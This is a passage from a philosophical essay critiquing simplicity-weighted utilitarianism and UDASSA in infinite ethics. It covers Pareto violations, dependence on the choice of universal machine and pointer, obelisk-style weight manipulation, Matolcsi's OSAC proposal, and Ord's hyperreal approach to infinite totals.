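| P | 1 × 1/2 = 0.5 | 1.1 × 1/32 ≈ 0.034 |
| Q | 0 × 1/32 = 0 | 0.1 × 1/2 = 0.05 |
| V | 0.5 | about 0.084 |

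V falls by more than four fifths, although both people are better off. This violates the Pareto principle for people, which holds that a change is an improvement if it makes some people better off and nobody worse off. The theory does satisfy a Pareto principle for rooms if welfare is bounded, because V then rises whenever some rooms gain and none lose. That principle doesn't apply to the swap, which makes room 1 much worse.

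In UDASSA's terms, observer-moments cannot move. P's moments in room 1 are gone, and different moments have appeared in room 4. A defender can add that any theory has to give priority to either people or moments. Carlsmith takes an example from the philosopher Frank Arntzenius in which Alice lives in a room, then Bob, then Cindy, and so on forever. In one world, each of them lives for 100 happy years. In another, each lives for 1,000 slightly less happy years. Every person has a better life overall in the second world, but the first is better at every time. If the weights depend only on the date, simplicity-weighted utilitarianism ranks the first world higher. Carlsmith prefers the second because he thinks people matter more fundamentally than times.

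In infinite worlds, no theory can satisfy both the Pareto principle and neutrality about who has which level of welfare. Suppose that people in rooms 1, 5, 9 and so on have good lives at +1, and everyone else is at 0. Then the people in rooms 3, 7, 11 and so on rise to +1 as well. The Pareto principle implies that this is an improvement. But both before and after the change, infinitely many people are at +1 and infinitely many are at 0, so each person in the first world can be paired with a person in the second who has the same welfare, leaving nobody out. If it doesn't matter who has which level of welfare, the two worlds are equally good, which contradicts the Pareto principle.

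Simplicity weighting agrees with the Pareto principle in this case, since the extra good lives add 3/16 to V. Giving up neutrality is therefore not a fault specific to the theory, and Carlsmith would also give it up before Pareto. But the two principles are compatible in finite populations, and simplicity weighting violates neutrality there too. The swap between P and Q shows that, even after giving up neutrality, it doesn't consistently satisfy Pareto.

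### The coin-flip defence

One reader of Carlsmith's essay argued that the objection about infinite suffering makes a counting mistake. In the reader's example, a fair coin is flipped until it lands tails, and you choose whether to suffer if this takes more than 100 flips or if it takes fewer than 100. The first option has infinitely many bad outcomes (101 flips, 102 flips and so on), and the second has only 99. But the chance of needing more than 100 flips is 2^−100, or about one in 10^30, while needing fewer than 100 is almost certain, so the first option is the better choice. By analogy, the fact that infinitely many people suffer in the corridor doesn't show that the world is bad overall, because their combined weight may be small.

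The number of outcomes also depends on how one divides them. "More than 100 flips" could be treated as one outcome instead of infinitely many without changing its probability. The reader suggested that the number of people similarly depends on where one draws the boundaries between them, so a theory should consider the total weight of good and bad experience, not the number of people who have it.

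A second reader replied that a single tail deserves more weight than a thousand heads followed by a tail because it is more probable, roughly as if it happened in 2^1000 times as many universes. Carlsmith's examples specify what happens, so they have no such differences in probability. The response was that weights needn't come from counting equally likely cases. In quantum mechanics, for example, there is no obvious set of such cases behind the probabilities.

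This response shows that unequal weights are mathematically legitimate, but the two examples still differ. A series of coin flips has only one outcome, and the outcomes that don't occur hurt nobody. In the corridor, everyone from room 4 onwards actually suffers. The analogy works if a small weight means that a person's suffering is less likely or less real, but if it only means that someone cares less about the suffering, the analogy doesn't justify caring less.

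### People who are equally real

Carlsmith objects that all unequal weights are "arbitrary discrimination" because they favour some people's interests without good grounds, and that people in complicated locations are "no less real" than anyone else. Carlsmith considers simplicity an even stranger basis for moral weight than distance in space or time, since it is unclear whether a location's simplicity plays any role in how people ordinarily see the world.

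This objection applies especially strongly to the care interpretation, under which everyone is equally real. The person in room 1,000,000 then matters less only because somebody cares less about them. Dai's point that people may have arbitrary values explains how such weights are possible, but someone who cared less about people with long surnames could make the same point.

Defenders can reply that the weights come from treating equally all the infinite sequences of coin tosses that a universal machine could read. Short programs begin more of these sequences than long ones do, so locations with short programs come up more often, even though nobody chose to favor them.

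But only the people have welfare, and someone in room 1 has one life, however many sequences begin with a program that locates the room. A defender can still say that a finite total for infinitely many people requires unequal weights. That argument doesn't apply to finite worlds, where equal weights work and simplicity weighting still gives the person in room 1 sixteen times the moral weight of the person in room 4.

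## How much depends on the choice of prior and pointer

The person in room 1 counts sixteen times as much as the person in room 4 only because of the code words the gamma code gives their rooms. A different code or a different universal machine would change the ratio.

### Changing the machine

A result called the invariance theorem limits how far the weights can move. Let U and V be two universal machines. Since V can run any program, some translating program makes V imitate U. If this translator is c bits long, every n-bit program for U becomes a program of n + c bits for V, with the translator at the front. Each output x therefore keeps at least a fixed fraction of its weight:

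m_V(x) ≥ 2^(−c) × m_U(x)

A translator in the other direction gives the opposite limit. If neither translator is longer than c bits, the two machines' weights differ by at most a factor of 2^c for every x.

That factor can be enormous. A hundred bits is about a dozen typed characters, less than most translators would need, and 2^100 is about 10^30. Suppose A and B have equal weights on U. Under the theorem, A's weight on V could be 10^30 times B's if only one of the two weights changes, and 10^60 times B's if A's rises and B's falls. At a ratio of 10^30, a minute's headache for A would matter as much as a headache for B that lasted more than a hundred trillion times the age of the universe.

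For any person, such as the one in room 1,000,000, we can easily build a machine V that gives them a weight of more than 1/2. If a program starts with 1, V immediately outputs this person's experience and stops. If it starts with 0, V runs the remaining bits as U would. V is still universal, and its programs still mark their own end, but everyone else has half the weight they had on U. This is consistent with the theorem, because a translator that makes U imitate V has to contain a description of the chosen person. The harder that person is to describe on U, the larger c becomes.

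Finney (2005), in *Problems with the Universal Distribution*, thought it a good sign that different machines agree up to a constant, but worried that this was not enough. If one machine makes a coin more likely to land heads and another makes tails more likely, they can't both be right. He hoped that one machine would someday turn out to be the obvious standard, though he admitted that this might sound unlikely. Choosing the simplest machine would not solve the problem, because a machine's simplicity depends on the language used to describe it.

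### Why evidence doesn't correct the choice

The constant is little cause for worry in predictions, because evidence can outweigh it. Suppose a machine gives a false hypothesis prior odds of 2^100 to 1 over a true one. Each observation that is twice as likely under the true hypothesis halves these odds. After 100 such observations the two hypotheses are equally probable, and after 130 the odds are about a billion to one in favour of the true one.

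Unlimited evidence would eventually make the choice of machine irrelevant, but Matolcsi (2026) objects in *Probabilities are not the right concept* that people have to act on limited evidence. On some machine, "the laws of physics plus Bigfoot in the next room" is a very short program, and someone deciding whether to open the door needs a reason to reject that machine now.

Even unlimited evidence would not stop moral weights from depending on the choice of universal Turing machine, because observers cannot feel their own weight and no experiment could measure it. Evidence also can't separate hypotheses that predict the same observations. If the chosen machine gives a high prior to our universe being a perfect simulation run inside another perfect simulation, nothing we see will change the odds. Similarly, two people in identical rooms see exactly the same things, so their observations can't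 change the ratio between their weights that the machine set.

### Worlds that no program can compute

Dai (2007), in *against UD+ASSA, part 2*, argued that the universal distribution cannot be an objective measure. It would be objective only if one machine were uniquely suitable for defining it, and Dai wrote about the justification for preferring such a machine: "We don't even know what that justification might look like."

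Dai also objected that computable structures are only a small part of mathematics. A halting oracle, for example, is an imaginary device that correctly answers whether any given program will eventually stop. No program can do this, so no program can simulate a world with a halting oracle, and the universal distribution gives that world zero weight. Dai once asked what we should think if advanced aliens, who had otherwise proved trustworthy, told us they had a halting oracle. If our prior contains only computable worlds, we have to be certain that they are wrong.

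Giving uncomputable worlds zero weight is even stranger when the weights are moral weights. People in an uncomputable world could still get some weight from programs that spell out their experiences bit by bit, or from computable worlds where the same experiences occur. But their own world would add nothing, however many of them suffered there. Anyone who isn't certain that uncomputable worlds are impossible has to give them some weight when making decisions, and Dai saw no grounds for certainty.

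Dai's proposed substitute was a "set theoretic universal measure", in which a structure's weight falls with the length of its description in a formal theory of sets. This covers far more of mathematics, including halting oracles. But one still has to choose among many formal set theories, and some possible structures may not be describable as sets. Dai's example was a device that decides whether any given statement about sets is true, and each richer language seems to leave out a more powerful oracle of this kind.

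Dai worried that people might build the universal distribution into an AI, which would always deny that anything uncomputable exists, whatever it observed. Bruno Marchal, another member of the everything-list, replied that even Peano arithmetic, a simple formal theory of the whole numbers, can show that uncomputable things exist. But an AI could prove theorems about halting oracles and still give no weight to a world that contains one.

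Dai concluded that we don't need an objective measure, because the weights can express how much someone cares about each outcome. Nobody then has to find the correct machine, but people are also free to choose one like V that favours their own family.

### Whose pointer is shortest?

Even if people agreed on a machine, they would still have to work out which pointers are short on it. Carlsmith illustrates this with a case he calls "God's weird coin toss". If a coin lands heads, God creates ten identical people in a row of ten rooms. The rooms are numbered from left to right with the first ten primes, 2 to 29, and the people wear larger and larger hats from right to left. Every second hat has a pigeon on it singing a Britney Spears song, each less popular than the last, and the third pigeon from the right will one day invent artificial general intelligence. If the coin lands tails, God creates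 90 rooms on a similar plan, but the pigeons' neurons are twice as thick and made of gold.

If you wake up as one of these people, a rule that favours worlds in proportion to the number of people in your situation gives heads a probability of 10%. A rule that divides the probability first between the worlds, and then among the people in each, gives 50%. UDASSA gives no answer until someone works out whether the shortest pointers identify people by primes, hats, pigeons, songs or something else.

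The same uncertainty affects how much each person matters. Suppose the coin landed heads and the pointer is the room number in the gamma code. The person on the far left, in room 2, has a 3-bit code word, and the person on the far right, in room 29, has a 9-bit one, so the person on the left has 64 times the weight of the person on the right. If the pointer instead counts hats from the smallest upwards, the person on the far right is number 1, with a 1-bit code word, and the person on the far left is number 10, with a 7-bit one, so the ratio is reversed.

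Some pointers would remove these differences but still give different probabilities for heads. A program that chooses a person at random from everyone in the world gives 50%. One that chooses a random place gives 10%, because 90 rooms fill nine times as much space as ten. Carlsmith sees no reason to think that either is the shortest possible program, though he met people who discussed UDASSA as if these were the main options. In the language of physics, a pointer to a quark might even be shorter than a pointer to a person, since "observer" is complicated to define in a program.

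Christiano's best-known example depends on the same kind of assumption. A computer two atoms thick is running a simulation of a person, and someone splits it into two computers, each one atom thick, which both continue the simulation. If the split doubled the person's moral weight, the doubling would have to happen at some point during the separation, and it is hard to say when. Christiano's solution is that the thick computer already counted double, because it has two equally short descriptions, one for each layer.

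Dai pointed out an uncomfortable consequence of this. Suppose you live on the thick computer and can either move to a thin one or let a coin flip decide whether your simulation is shut down. Both options halve your expected weight, so you should be indifferent between them, even though you would not notice the move and the coin flip might end your life.

The doubling also assumes that pointers pick out atoms. One reader suggested that a pointer could find the computer at an early stage and then track it through time. Removing a layer would barely change such a program, so it would barely change the person's weight. Another advocate of UDASSA agrees with Christiano that splitting the computer hardly changes the total weight, but denies that the thick computer counted double beforehand. On this view, the pointer locates the computer's pattern, and the number of layers makes little difference.

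When nobody knows whose pointer is shortest, treating people equally is a natural fallback. Carlsmith considers this for the ten people in the heads world. One of them may have far more weight than the rest, but if each is equally likely to be that person, their expected weights are equal. In finite populations, this avoids many of the unpleasant results of simplicity weighting, but only because the simplicity weights no longer have any effect.

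The fallback cannot work for infinitely many people, because averaging over the possible pointers still leaves a finite total weight that they can't share equally. Some must count for more than others, and ignorance gives no reason to favour anyone in particular. The fallback also doesn't settle the probability of heads, which depends on how two worlds compare. Carlsmith regards a quick calculation of how much a negative Covid test should change one's mind as a rough version of an ideal calculation, but with pointers he feels he is only guessing what the ideal calculation would say.

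### Obelisks and printed worlds

Even if everyone agreed on how to locate observers, people could change their own weight by making themselves easier to find. Matolcsi imagines a universe full of civilisations, one of which builds a golden obelisk larger than any other. A program can then locate that civilisation as "the one with the largest obelisk". If there are 2^80 civilisations and picking one by number takes 80 bits, while the phrase about the obelisk takes 30, the builders' weight rises by a factor of 2^50, or about 10^15, and a party around the obelisk would do more good than a quadrillion equally enjoyable parties elsewhere.

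Other civilisations have the same incentive to build a larger obelisk. Matolcsi thinks the race might do some good at first by shifting weight from lifeless rocks to inhabited planets, but expects it to become zero-sum soon. Agreements to limit the race would help, though some civilisations would probably break them. The obelisk is partly a joke, and Matolcsi expects real competitors to run enormous but easily described computations instead, such as finding very late digits of π.

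A stranger strategy gives weight to a world without anyone running the program that describes it. Suppose people whose universe will run out of energy design an ideal world with unlimited time and resources, and include scans of their own brains in its program. The scans make the program billions of bits long, so the ideal world's weight is negligible. The designers then print the program on surfaces all over the galaxies, until it is the most common text in their universe. If their universe takes w bits to describe, and "find the most common text and run it as a program" takes d bits, the ideal world has a weight of at least 2^−(w + d), however long the text is. On the view that weights measure how real things are, printing the program makes the ideal world more real.

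One reader of Matolcsi's essay asked whether the speed prior would stop these tricks. The speed prior, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed as an alternative to the universal distribution, penalises programs for running time as well as length. As Matolcsi understands it, the penalty is roughly the logarithm of the running time, so doubling the time adds one bit to the penalty. Aliens who lived six billion years after the Big Bang would have an advantage over us of about one bit, which we could easily overcome with a bigger obelisk.

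The reader replied that finding the largest obelisk, or the most common text, might mean simulating the universe far into the future. Matolcsi answered that ordinary programs for locating people on Earth already have to simulate more than 13 billion years. Searching only the first 100 billion years takes about seven times as long, a penalty of only three bits. The speed prior would cancel a 50-bit advantage only if the search took about 10^15 times as long. Matolcsi also objected to a harsher penalty because it would favour hypotheses in which the world began yesterday.

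### Choosing the weights by judgement

If the weights only express care, people can refuse to care about obelisks. Matolcsi does this and gives up the formula altogether. A finite total doesn't require simplicity weights. For example, one could rank all possible worlds by how dramatic they are and give the most dramatic a weight of 1/2, the next 1/4, and so on. These weights sum to 1, and Matolcsi finds them about as compelling as weights based on mathematical simplicity.

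*An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities*, the last part of the same 2026 series, sets out Matolcsi's own proposal, Optimization with Subjective Allocation of Care (OSAC). A person using OSAC divides their care among many probability distributions over worlds and moments, and caps the value that each can contribute, so unlimited welfare can't make the total infinite. For example, someone might give 2% of their care to a distribution over all points in space and time whose weight declines gradually with time. Filling every point with joy would achieve 2% of everything the person wants, and discovering a hundred times as many stars would not raise this to 200%.

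Matolcsi gives only about 0.1% of the initial care to simple worlds, but still acts mainly for their benefit. Someone who cares about the most dramatic worlds can do little for them from a world where all objects fall with the same acceleration and there are no dragons. Given such limits, Matolcsi estimates that about 99% of a person's influence on what they care about comes through worlds with ordinary physical laws, but calls the numbers "kind of made up".

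OSAC can exclude obelisks and printed worlds with what Matolcsi calls a "no shenanigans" clause, but some of its distributions average over all living beings, which has odd results. If a hundred people are suffering and nobody else exists, adding a hundred happy people halves the share of suffering without helping the original hundred. Even someone who cared only about reducing suffering might then have a reason to fill the universe with happy life. Matolcsi is least comfortable with this conclusion, and also worries that people could adjust the weights in any dilemma to get the answer they want. Such weights can record someone's moral judgements but give little independent help in making them.

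### Infinite totals without weights

In *Evaluating the Infinite*, Ord (2025) rejects the assumption that infinity plus one equals infinity. He uses the hyperreals, which Bostrom had also considered, and represents an infinite sum by the sequence of its running totals. If 1 + 1 + 1 + … has the infinite value ω, then 2 + 2 + 2 + … has the value 2ω, because its running totals are always twice as large.

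Applied to the numbered corridor, this method avoids several of the worst results of simplicity weighting:

| Case | Simplicity-weighted total | Hyperreal total |
|---|---|---|
| Three people at +1 move from rooms 100–102 to rooms 1–3 | Rises from 3/8,192 to 3/4 | Stays at 3 |
| Rooms 1–3 are at +1 and all others at −1 | 1/2 | 6 − ω |
| P and Q swap rooms 1 and 4, and each gains 0.1 | Falls from 0.5 to about 0.084 | Rises from 1 to 1.2 |

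Bostrom objected that the hyperreals depend on an arbitrary choice of ultrafilter. Ord responds by accepting only the conclusions that hold for every ultrafilter and treating the rest as indeterminate. The sum 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … is either −ω/2 or ω/2 + 1/2, depending on the ultrafilter, so whether it is positive is indeterminate. But adding 7 to one of its terms is an improvement under every ultrafilter. A drawback of this approach is that it leaves some pairs of worlds unranked.

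The order of the people still matters. If +2s and −1s alternate along the corridor, the total is about ω/2. If three −1s follow every +2, it is about −ω/4, although both corridors contain infinitely many people of each kind. Ord accepts this, because no theory that satisfies the Pareto principle can ignore every infinite rearrangement. But he cannot see how to apply the method to a set of people who come in no particular order. For value spread through space, he adds up what lies inside ever-larger spheres or cubes around a starting point, but most physicists think real space has no privileged point. Simplicity weights have a similar problem if they depend on positions measured from a starting point.

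Ord's method is also fanatical, meaning that any fixed chance of an infinitely good outcome, however small, beats every finite good. Simplicity weights avoid this if welfare is capped. Ord suspects that the solution lies in limits on how much morality can demand rather than in how we assign values to infinite outcomes.

*PSA*, a 2026 LessWrong post, proposes extending Ord's idea to all possible realities and adding up everything one cares about across them, without weighting them by any measure. The post concedes that the result depends on the order of summation and that the problem of Boltzmann brains returns. It suggests that the only principled order may be one that a universal machine provides, which might bring back some form of simplicity weighting. A commenter on *PSA* noted that simplicity weighting doesn't require hyperreals, because giving equal weight to all programs of length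 L already produces it as L grows without limit.
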